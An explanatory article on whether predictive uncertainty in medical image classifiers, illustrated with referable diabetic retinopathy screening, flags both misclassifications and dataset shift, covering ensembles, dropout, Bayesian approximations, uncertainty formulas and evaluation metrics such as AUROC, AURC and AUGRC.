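# Does predictive uncertainty in medical image classifiers flag both misclassifications and dataset shift?

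## What are the two jobs asked of a medical classifier's uncertainty?

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, to one of a fixed set of diagnoses. Today it is nearly always a neural network, and it learns the task from images that experts have labelled. A probabilistic classifier also gives a probability for each diagnosis, and from those probabilities a developer can compute how uncertain a prediction is. Researchers and hospitals want to use that uncertainty both to identify wrong diagnoses and to detect images unlike those in the training data.

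Screening for diabetic retinopathy is a convenient example. The disease is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and it is a leading cause of blindness. Experts grade a retinal photograph from 0 (no retinopathy) through 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) and 3 (severe) to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). A screening programme mainly needs to know whether the patient should see an ophthalmologist, which international guidelines recommend from grade 2 upwards. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021) therefore merged the five grades into two classes, 0–1 and 2–4 (called "referable"), for its public test of uncertainty methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) used the same two classes.

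### From a photograph to a probability

The network first reduces the pixels to a list of numbers that summarise the picture, its features. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the score of class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose a photograph gets a score of 2.0 for "referable" and 0.5 for "non-referable". The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The larger probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is the simplest confidence score in use, and one minus this probability can serve as the uncertainty. More elaborate scores use entropy or compare several predictions for the same image.

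Softmax probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. A classifier given a photograph of an eyelid would still divide that total between "referable" and "non-referable", because it has no "neither" class.

### Referral to a clinician

In the pipeline that Band and colleagues describe, the hospital sets an uncertainty threshold γ. A medical expert reviews any photograph with uncertainty at or above γ, and the automated diagnosis stands for the rest. Coverage is the share of cases in which the automated diagnosis stands. An evaluator can also fix coverage directly instead of setting a threshold. Mardhani sent roughly the most uncertain fifth of photographs to human review (73 of 366 in one dataset) and counted errors among the remaining 293.

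"Refer" has two meanings here. A referable patient needs an eye specialist, while a referred case needs a human to look at the photograph because the model's answer, whether "referable" or "not referable", is too uncertain to use on its own.

A hospital could also miss fewer patients by lowering the probability at which a photograph counts as referable, normally 0.5. Mardhani tested this as a control. On the harder of two datasets, a plain softmax model caught every referable case only when the cut-off fell to 0.03, and at that cut-off it also classified about nine in ten non-referable photographs as referable. A low cut-off takes up specialist appointments, while deferral takes up readers' time. Some safeguard of this kind is worthwhile because the two kinds of error have such different consequences. In retinopathy grading, according to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a false positive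 leads only to a follow-up examination, while missing a sight-threatening case does irreversible harm.

### Two jobs, four cases

Misclassification detection means ranking a model's predictions by uncertainty so that wrong ones rank above right ones. Shift detection means separating familiar images from those drawn from a different distribution. For single images, the literature calls this out-of-distribution detection. An image can be familiar or shifted, and its prediction can be right or wrong, so there are four cases.

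| Image and prediction | Clinical example | Uncertainty wanted for finding errors | Uncertainty wanted for detecting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | A clear photograph of a healthy retina from a clinic that supplied training data; prediction "non-referable" | Low | Low |
| Familiar, wrong | A photograph from the same clinic, just over the border from mild to moderate disease; prediction "non-referable" | High | Low |
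| Shifted, right | Severe retinopathy, shown to a model whose training data stopped at moderate; prediction "referable" | Low | High |
| Shifted, wrong | A malignant skin lesion from another hospital that resembles the benign lesions in the training data; prediction "benign" | High | High |

In the middle two rows, the two jobs require opposite uncertainty scores. The severe retinopathy example comes from an experiment by Band and colleagues, who trained models only on grades 0 to 2 and tested them on grades 3 and 4. Many signs of moderate disease reappear in severe disease in a stronger form, so they expected a good model to classify these photographs correctly but with increased uncertainty. That increase helps detect the shift, but it makes misclassifications harder to pick out because correct diagnoses then rank among the errors when cases are sorted by uncertainty.

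The skin lesion example comes from Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. They tested a classifier on images from a cancer centre that was left out of the training data. Some of that centre's malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and the classifier labelled them benign with high confidence. A silent failure is a wrong prediction that raises no flag because the classifier's confidence is high. Bungert and colleagues also found silent failures on lung scans from the same source as the training images, where a malignant nodule looked like a typical benign one.

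A classifier can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and still fail silently. If it gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 photographs and 900 of the answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But 100 patients have a wrong diagnosis with the same confidence as the other 900, so no confidence threshold can separate them. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, therefore studied misclassification detection on familiar data as a separate task. They found that better calibration or better behaviour on foreign images did not necessarily come with better detection of misclassifications.

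### The kinds of shift

"Shifted" can mean several things. Most of the medical names for them come from *Causality matters in medical imaging*, in which Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish the image, the diagnosis and the patient's actual anatomy, and ask which link between them has changed.

Image corruption damages the picture. Bungert and colleagues simulated it with brightness changes, motion blur, distortion and noise. Acquisition shift comes from a different scanner, site or imaging protocol, which makes the same anatomy look different in the image. *RadEdit* (2023) lists several things that can change, including resolution, contrast, patient positioning and markings on the image. Population shift means that the patients differ in age, sex or ethnicity, and therefore in anatomy.

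Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is. Band and colleagues trained on EyePACS, a large collection of photographs from the United States in which about 19% are referable, and tested on APTOS, a collection from India in which about 41% are. No single photograph bears any mark of that difference, yet it alters the right probability for each of them. If prevalence were the only thing to change, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of referable disease by (0.41/0.59) ÷ (0.19/0.81), or about 3. A photograph with a probability of 0.40 in the American clinics would then deserve about 0.66 in the Indian ones, and would cross the cut-off. (In reality the Indian photographs also come from other patients and other equipment, and are noisier. Shifts seldom travel alone.)

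In a manifestation shift, a known disease takes a form absent from the training data. Bungert and colleagues produced this shift by withholding one benign and one malignant subtype of skin lesion from training. Some of the withheld benign lesions had the rough surface and irregular shape that indicated malignancy in the training data, so these features now pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The severe retinopathy in the table is also a manifestation shift, but there the features learned in training still help.

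Semantic shift occurs when an image belongs to a class the model was not trained on. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) gives the example of breast tissue datasets, many of which leave out borderline lesions and the rarer carcinoma subtypes because they are scarce or hard to annotate. Whether a shift is semantic depends on the model's labels as much as on the image. A grade 4 photograph is a semantic shift for a model that can only answer 0, 1 or 2, but not for one that chooses between referable and non-referable, because one of those two labels is correct.

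### Which images need a flag

Under semantic shift, every answer available to the model is wrong, so flagging misclassifications and flagging shift both require flagging every such image. The dispute is over covariate shift, in which the images change but the meaning of the labels doesn't. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, include changes in scanner and patient group in this category, and *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) adds imaging view, image quality and pre-processing.

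Oh and colleagues argue that when images come from a new scanner, only the misclassified ones should be flagged. Developers work hard to make classifiers cope with new scanners, and that work is wasted if a detector rejects every image from them. For a clinic that has just bought another make of retinal camera, coverage would be zero. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives this concern some support. It found that, on everyday photographs, detectors strict enough to reject three quarters of the images from new classes also discarded many shifted images that the classifier had got right. Averly and Chao go further and let the deployed model's own predictions determine what counts as out-of-distribution, as *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports. This definition merges the two jobs. It also makes an image's status depend on the model, and nobody can determine that status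 without knowing the true diagnosis.

Others want all covariate-shifted images flagged. Most researchers use "out-of-distribution" only for new classes, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), but some include covariate shift because it often lowers accuracy. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat skin photographs with a doctor's ink marks as images to detect, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. Such marks degrade performance and, unlike a change of scanner, are not noted in the records that accompany the image, so they can be detected only from the image itself.

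The rule of Oh and colleagues seems better for a hospital that already knows its model works on its own patients. A newly equipped hospital may not learn its model's error rate for a long time because, as Castro and colleagues point out, images in clinical use arrive without confirmed diagnoses. For that hospital, a warning that the whole stream of images has changed is useful even if most of the model's answers are right. The warning should go to whoever maintains the system, since a clinician reading one photograph can do little with it.

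Semantic shift calls for a flag on every image, while acquisition, population and manifestation shift call for flags only on the images the model misclassifies. The same is true of corruption, unless the photograph is too poor for an expert to grade. Such a photograph should be flagged whatever the model predicted, because the patient needs a new one. Prevalence shift is a property of a batch, so it calls for no special flag on any single image. Roschewitz and colleagues look for it by comparing the model's outputs on a hundred or more images with its outputs on a reference set. Recalibrating the outputs can correct for a change in prevalence, but the same correction may badly damage calibration if the real cause was a new scanner.

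### The hope under test

We can picture each photograph as a point on a map, with similar photographs close together. Referable cases fill one region and non-referable cases another, and the two overlap around the border between mild and moderate disease. Large parts of the map contain no training photographs. Ideally, uncertainty is high both in the overlap, where most errors on familiar images should fall, and in the empty parts, where shifted images should land. Band and colleagues require a good model to assign high uncertainty to any photograph that might lead to an error because it shows unfamiliar signs of disease, contains artefacts or comes from different equipment, so that an expert will see it.

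Softmax alone handles only overlap between the classes. With two classes, the probability depends on the difference between their scores, and the last layer typically computes each score as a weighted sum of the features. On the border between the classes, the difference is zero and both probabilities are 0.5. Moving straight away from the border increases both the difference and the confidence, whether or not there are training photographs nearby. Methods that compare several networks try to fix this, on the idea that networks that agree where training data constrain them may disagree where there are no data.

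Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that any such repair can succeed. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits the image, which is a separate question from whether the image came from somewhere else. Training a network only to tell the known classes apart does not require it to learn the second. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an airplane if the airplane happens to have features that separate the two animals. A model can also be uncertain about a familiar kind of image, such as a retina on the border between grades 1 and 2. They extend the objection to ensembles and Bayesian methods. The objection applies most directly to shift detection as a job in its own right. The referral test of Band and colleagues requires less, because it scores only the diagnoses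 the model keeps. Failing to flag an unfamiliar haemorrhage does not hurt the score if the model classifies it correctly.

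## How is the spread of predictions turned into an uncertainty score?

A trained network gives the same probability every time it processes the same photograph, so developers must change either the network or the photograph between runs to get a spread of predictions. They average the resulting probabilities to reach a diagnosis and use a formula to turn the differences between them into an uncertainty score. The formulas are the same for every method, but the meaning of the score depends on what the developers changed.

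### Two kinds of uncertainty

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divides uncertainty by whether more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain because it is inherent in the data. Its sources include sensor noise and disagreement between the experts who label the images. If half of all experts grade a retina 1 and the other half grade it 2, a network trained on ten times as many photographs should still give each grade a probability of about 0.5.

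Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. It should be high where training images are sparse or missing, such as for a type of haemorrhage absent from the training photographs. Band and colleagues also count as epistemic the uncertainty that comes from the limits of the model's design and from training runs that end in a poor solution.

"More data" here means more of the same kind. A different type of scan might settle the grade of the borderline retina, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for a model limited to the photograph.

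### The single network as baseline

Ordinary training ends with one setting of a network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that its output depends on. Band and colleagues use a network trained this way as their baseline and point out that its softmax output can represent aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty, because there is no output from a second setting to compare it with.

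The accuracy of even the aleatoric part depends on training. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026), in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, warn that this does not directly force the predicted probabilities to match how often the model is right. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities get the best score on average. The two claims are compatible because that average is over the whole population of images. On a finite training set, a large network can lower its cross-entropy further by pushing the probabilities of the training labels towards 1.

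The rule also does not constrain the classifier's outputs for images from outside that population, so softmax confidence can rise on images far from the training data. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a case in which softmax confidence reaches 1.

### Changing the network

Many settings of the weights fit the training photographs about equally well. Bayesian statistics describes them with a posterior distribution, p(w | D), which gives the probability of each setting w in the light of the training data D. The ideal prediction for an image x averages over all the settings:

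p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so developers approximate it by averaging the predictions from a limited number, T, of weight settings.

Deep ensembles produce multiple predictions for each image by training several networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start each network from different random weights, shuffle the training images into a different order, and average the networks' probabilities. They use five networks by default, which requires five training runs and five predictions per image. Each network trains on all the images. They also tried training each network on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct images, but results got worse.

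The spread of an ensemble's predictions shows how much a diagnosis depends on chance variation in training. It cannot show mistakes that all the members make, which can arise because they share the same images, labels and architecture. For example, a malignant lesion that looks benign by the standards of the training data may mislead all five networks in the same way. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do not regard the ensemble as a Bayesian average. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the available models is true and is meant to identify it, while an ensemble combines several imperfect models into a better one.

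Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any small group of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same photograph through the network T times, and average the results. They showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a known statistical model, the deep Gaussian process, which lets them treat each pass as an approximate draw from a posterior. The method works on any network already trained with dropout. It requires T passes per photograph, but these can run in parallel.

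The width of this spread depends partly on the dropout rate the developer picks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation when the developer hasn't tuned that rate to the training data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. Valdenegro-Toro's comparison on simulated data gives this doubt some support. In a regression task, the dropout spread barely changed as the training set grew, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. The spread did shrink in a classification task.

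The position of dropout in the network also matters. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, looked for breast cancer metastases in microscope images of lymph nodes. They put dropout only before the last layer, with a rate of 0.5, and ran 50 passes per image. All 50 passes therefore started from the same features and differed only in which ones, roughly half, reached the last layer. The spread of their predictions cannot show whether those features were a poor summary of the image.

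Variational Bayesian networks learn a distribution over the weights during training. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a well-known version, Bayes by Backprop, which replaces each weight with a bell curve that has its own mean and width. Training minimises

KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | w)]

where q is the distribution that all the bell curves form together. The second term is the usual training error, averaged over weights drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from the prior, a distribution that the developer chose before seeing any data. Without that term, the widths could shrink towards zero and leave an ordinary network. For each prediction, the computer draws a fresh set of weights from q.

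Gal and Ghahramani note that this doubles the number of parameters. Valdenegro-Toro reports that Bayes by Backprop fails to converge on large models, and that training can still break down with Flipout, a refinement that gives each image in a batch its own random draw. The spread also depends on a strong simplification, because the standard version, which Band and colleagues tested, treats the bell curves as independent. In a real network, one weight can often rise without harm if another falls, and independent curves cannot represent this. Band and colleagues therefore also tested ensembles of Bayesian networks, in case any single approximation was poor.

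The Laplace approximation adds the bell curve after training. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) centres the curve on the final weights and takes its width from the curvature of the training loss there. The curve is narrow where changing a weight raises the loss steeply, because the data determine that weight closely, and wide where the loss is flat. The calculation needs the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, which for 25 million weights would have more than 600 trillion entries. Developers therefore simplify the matrix or apply the method to only the last layer. With software such as *laplax* (2025), they can apply it to a network that somebody else trained.

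With two classes, the effect of the last-layer version is easy to calculate. Let m be the difference between the two raw scores. The bell curve over the weights gives this difference a variance v, and a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

For a difference of 3, the ordinary softmax probability is 0.95. A variance of 9 lowers it to 0.80. If all the features of the photograph grow by the same factor, m and √v also grow by that factor, ignoring any constant term. The probability then levels off at 0.83, whereas the ordinary softmax probability would approach 1. This limits overconfidence far from the training data, provided that the network places unfamiliar photographs far from that data in feature space.

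SWAG fits a bell curve to weights recorded during training. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) start from a trained network and continue training with large, constant steps, so that the weights keep moving around the solution. They record the weights at regular intervals, such as once per pass through the training data, and use the mean and spread of these recordings to set the curve. Apart from the longer training, the method mainly needs extra storage for K + 2 sets of numbers, each as large as the network, where K is the number of recent deviations from the mean that it keeps. Many networks also rescale their features with averages measured on training images, and the developer has to update those averages for each new draw of weights.

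Laplace and SWAG each describe the area around one solution. Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG's curve matched the shape of the posterior well within one basin, the low-loss region around a solution. Other training runs may end in other basins, which the curve does not describe. A deep ensemble covers several basins but takes only one point from each. In experiments by Daxberger and colleagues, Laplace was competitive with more popular methods and required less computation, and they call it a misconception that a local method must perform worse.

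### Changing the photograph

Test-time augmentation keeps the network fixed and alters the image. *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) lists flips, rotations, contrast changes and added noise as typical alterations. The network classifies each altered copy, and the variation among its predictions is the spread. The method requires no training and no access to the weights, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial product that it cannot modify. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used 50 copies per image. Their ensemble of five networks needed five training runs but only five predictions per image.

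This spread measures how much a prediction depends on details that should not affect the diagnosis. It does not measure how the prediction would change with other settings of the weights, and a network can make the same mistake on all 50 copies. If the developers used the same alterations in training, as Pocevičiūtė and colleagues did, the network has been trained to ignore them, which should narrow the spread. The alterations must also preserve the evidence an expert would use. If a blur erases small haemorrhages, the spread partly measures the effect of losing them.

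### The formulas

Let p_t,k be the probability that prediction t gives to class k, and let p̄_k be the average of these over all T predictions. With two classes, p_t and p̄ without a class index stand for the probability of "referable". The entropy of any set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and with two classes it peaks at 1 bit when both have 0.5. The usual scores are:

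- Maximum softmax probability: max_k p̄_k
- Variance (two classes): (1/T) Σ_t (p_t − p̄)²
- Predictive entropy: H(p̄)
- Expected entropy: (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)
- Mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average of the T predictions, and expected entropy is the average of their entropies. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. Averaging probabilities that differ moves them towards the middle and raises the entropy, so mutual information is never negative. It is zero only when all T predictions are the same. It is also the average amount we would learn about the diagnosis by finding out which setting of the weights was right.

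Researchers usually treat predictive entropy as total uncertainty, expected entropy as its aleatoric part and mutual information as its epistemic part. Variance is closely related to mutual information. For a binary diagnosis, total uncertainty can also be measured as p̄(1 − p̄), which equals the average of p_t(1 − p_t), the aleatoric part, plus the variance of p_t, the epistemic part. Band and colleagues use total uncertainty to decide which cases to refer, because either kind can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

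These readings need care. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also calculate mutual information from augmented copies of an image, and there it cannot measure doubt about the weights, because the weights never change. Valdenegro-Toro adds that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are valid only within the training distribution, since the network learned them from the training data. Huang and colleagues go further and write that probabilistic methods fail to distinguish the two kinds at all. (Some other scores need no spread, and measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.)

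### Five networks, one diagnosis

Suppose an ensemble of five networks classifies four retinal photographs. The first column of the table gives each network's probability of "referable", and the entropies and mutual information are in bits.

| Five probabilities | Mean | Maximum softmax probability | Variance | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
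| A: 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| B: 0.50 from all five | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C: 0.95 from three, 0.05 from two | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| D: 0.99 from all five, but the patient is healthy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

For photograph C, the mean is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.59. The predictive entropy is −0.59 log₂ 0.59 − 0.41 log₂ 0.41, or 0.98. Each network is confident, and predictions of 0.95 and 0.05 both have an entropy of 0.29, so the average entropy is also 0.29. The mutual information is the difference, 0.98 − 0.29 = 0.69.

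Predictive entropy is almost the same for B and C. In B, every network is uncertain about the photograph, while in C, each network is confident but they disagree. Mutual information distinguishes these two cases, but it is zero for both A and B. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about half of predictions like B are wrong, compared with one in twenty of those like A, so someone looking for misclassifications would want B near the top of the list.

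Photograph D is a silent failure because all five networks make the same mistake with the same confidence. The variance and mutual information are therefore zero, and the predictive entropy is the lowest in the table. A hospital that refers its most uncertain cases would refer D last, whichever score it used. Adding more networks would help only if some of them made a different prediction.

With five members, the scores are also coarse. If one network gave photograph A a probability of 0.05 and the other four stayed at 0.95, the mutual information would rise from 0 to 0.49. A larger ensemble would show whether that network was a rare exception or one of many that disagree, but each added member requires another training run.

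### Entropy and maximum probability with two classes

In a binary task, predictive entropy and maximum softmax probability rank cases identically if they come from the same averaged prediction. Let m be the larger of the two averaged probabilities. It lies between 0.5 and 1, and the other probability is 1 − m, so the entropy is

H = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

The slope of this curve is log₂((1 − m)/m), which is negative for every maximum probability m above 0.5, so a photograph with a lower maximum probability always has a higher entropy. Both scores therefore rank photographs in the same order of uncertainty, and a hospital that refers the 200 most uncertain cases out of 1,000 would refer the same patients with either score. The AUROC for misclassification detection is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. It depends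 only on this order, so it is also the same for both scores.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues proposed a score based on the mean, 1 − 2(p̄ − 0.5)², and compared it with entropy. Both scores fall steadily as the averaged probability p̄ moves away from 0.5, so they must rank cases identically and have the same AUROC. On familiar images, the reported AUROCs agree to three decimals throughout; for example, both are 0.818 for the ensemble with the usual cut-off of 0.5. On images from a hospital in another country, however, they report 0.791 for the mean-based score and 0.766 for entropy. Something else must have differed between the two calculations, so their finding that the mean-based score performs better than entropy at a new hospital is invalid.

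Other comparisons on a binary task are informative. Mutual information can rank cases differently from predictive entropy, as photographs A, B and C show, and the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction can rank them differently from the entropy of a single network's prediction.

The equivalence also assumes that the classifier chooses the more probable class, which means a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose a screening programme lowers the cut-off to 0.1. A photograph with a 0.2 probability of being referable is now classified as referable, even though that is the less probable class. If the programme measures uncertainty as one minus the probability of the predicted class, this photograph scores 0.8 and ranks as more uncertain than one with a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.5. Entropy would rank them the other way round.

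With three or more classes, maximum probability and entropy can rank predictions differently, so they can flag different images at any cut-off. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a maximum of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a maximum of 0.6 and an entropy of 1.37 bits. The first prediction is more uncertain by maximum probability, but the second is more uncertain by entropy. Comparing the scores can therefore be useful for the five retinopathy grades, but not for the two-class split into "referable" and "non-referable".

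## How is success at each job measured, and how can the measures mislead?

Evaluators judge an uncertainty score by how it ranks the test images. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) treats both jobs as detection problems. A detector flags every image whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The images it should flag are the positives, and all others are the negatives. The true positive rate is the share of positives flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives flagged.

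Lowering the uncertainty threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second at every threshold. For either job, it is the chance that a random positive has a higher uncertainty score than a random negative, with ties counting as half.

### AUROC for each job

In misclassification detection, the positives are the wrong predictions and the negatives are the right ones. Suppose a model classifies ten retinal photographs, numbered from least to most uncertain, and gets photographs 4, 8 and 10 wrong. Pairing each of the three errors with each of the seven right answers gives 21 pairs. Photograph 4 is more uncertain than three of the right answers, photograph 8 than six of them, and photograph 10 than all seven. The error is more uncertain in 16 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

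In shift detection, the positives are the shifted images and the negatives are images from the in-distribution test set, whether or not the model classifies them correctly. Suppose photographs 5, 7 and 9 now show a disease the model has no label for. The other seven are in-distribution, and the model still misclassifies 4, 8 and 10. If we pair each shifted photograph with each in-distribution one, the model is more uncertain about the shifted photograph in 15 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC for shift detection is 0.71.

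The familiar errors lower this result because their high uncertainty counts against the score. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that such a test rewards a method for leaving familiar errors unflagged, although the stated purpose of most papers on shift detection is to catch a classifier's errors. For images from new classes, they propose removing the familiar errors from the test, which would raise the AUROC in the example to 11/12, or 0.92.

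Medical papers also use AUROC for diagnosis, with diseased patients as the positives. A classifier can have a high diagnostic AUROC and a low AUROC for misclassification detection, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports.

### The false positive rate at 80% true positive rate

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no hospital would use. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore also report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80%. They count correct predictions as positives, so this rate is the share of the model's errors that the hospital accepts when it keeps 80% of the correct predictions. In the ten-case example, the hospital must accept photographs 1 to 7 to keep at least 80% of the seven correct predictions. Those photographs include one of the three errors, so the rate is 33%.

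The same phrase means something else when errors are the positives. Catching at least 80% of three errors means catching all three, so the hospital has to refer photographs 4 to 10. These include four of the seven right answers, so the false positive rate is 57%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the evaluator also reverses the score. Some papers mix the two conventions. Huang and colleagues define "positive" as certain, but list an uncertain prediction that turns out to be wrong as a true positive.

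### Risk and coverage

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes with coverage, the share of cases the model decides itself rather than referring to clinicians. At each coverage level, the evaluator accepts the least uncertain cases, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Generalised risk divides the same errors by the number of all cases, including the referred ones. It equals the combined error rate of the model and clinicians if the clinicians make no mistakes on the referred cases.

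| Coverage | Last case accepted | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Generalised risk | Accuracy on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30% | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40% | Wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 50% | Right | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 60% | Right | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 70% | Right | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
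| 80% | Wrong | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 90% | Right | 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 100% | Wrong | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. Here it is 0.153, and lower is better. A random ranking would average 0.30, the model's error rate, and a perfect ranking, which puts the three errors last, would score 0.065.

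AURC gives great weight to confident errors. The error at place 4 adds 1/4, 1/5 and so on down to 1/10 to the risks being averaged, which accounts for 0.110 of the total of 0.153. At place 1, the same error would contribute 0.293. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight excessive. They accept selective risk as a way to tell a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, but object to averaging it over all thresholds. Because selective risk ignores the referred cases, they argue, the average no longer reflects the risk for patients in general.

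If the errors among the ten cases were at places 3, 9 and 10, AURC would be 0.174, and at places 6, 7 and 9 it would be 0.134, even though accuracy is 70% and misclassification AUROC is 0.76 in both cases. Traub and colleagues found a more extreme example on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, but its AURC was worse. This was due to a few confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels.

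AURC gives confident errors more weight because it divides by the number of accepted cases, which is small at low coverage. One could defend this weighting because confident errors are the dangerous ones in medicine, but few hospitals would buy a model to decide only a tenth of their cases. If some errors do more harm than others, the evaluator can give them more weight directly.

Traub and colleagues propose averaging the generalised risk instead, which gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Here the AUGRC, the mean over the ten levels, is 0.11. Moving the error from place 4 to place 1 would raise it only to 0.14, while AURC would more than double, to 0.336. When they ranked 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

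For simple right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC follows from the accuracy a and the misclassification AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The second term remains even when the ranking is perfect, and the first is added when the ranking places some errors below right answers. For the ten cases, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095. The mean in the table is higher because it averages over ten steps, while the formula assumes a continuous curve. The gap equals the error rate divided by twice the number of cases, so it is negligible on a large test set.

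### The accuracy-coverage curve and the rejection ratio

The accuracy-coverage curve is the risk-coverage curve turned upside down, as the last column of the table shows. Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, found that medical studies often use it, calling it "retained data versus accuracy". In seven of the 22 studies they reviewed, accuracy improved when the researchers discarded the most uncertain predictions.

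That is a low bar, because any ranking better than chance passes it on average. Accuracy also needn't rise steadily as coverage falls. In the ten cases, it goes from 70% at full coverage to 86% at 70% coverage, then falls to 75% at 40%. If a paper reports only one coverage level, that level may be a flattering one. Results are also hard to compare across papers. Kurz and colleagues describe two studies with the same lead author, one on mammograms and one on chest X-rays, that can't be compared because they use different metrics.

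The prediction rejection ratio measures how much better than random an uncertainty ranking is, relative to a perfect ranking. Malinin and colleagues plot the error rate that remains as the hospital refers more and more cases, starting with the most uncertain, to an expert who is always right. A random ranking gives, on average, a straight line from the model's error rate down to zero. A perfect ranking puts every error first, so its line reaches zero once the number of referrals equals the number of errors. The ratio is the area between the random line and the model's actual curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative if correct predictions tend to be more uncertain than wrong ones.

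In the ten-case example, the areas under the random, actual and perfect curves are 0.15, 0.095 and 0.045, so the ratio is (0.15 − 0.095)/(0.15 − 0.045), or 0.52. These areas are AUGRC values, so when each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, the formula above implies that the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which is AUROC on another scale.

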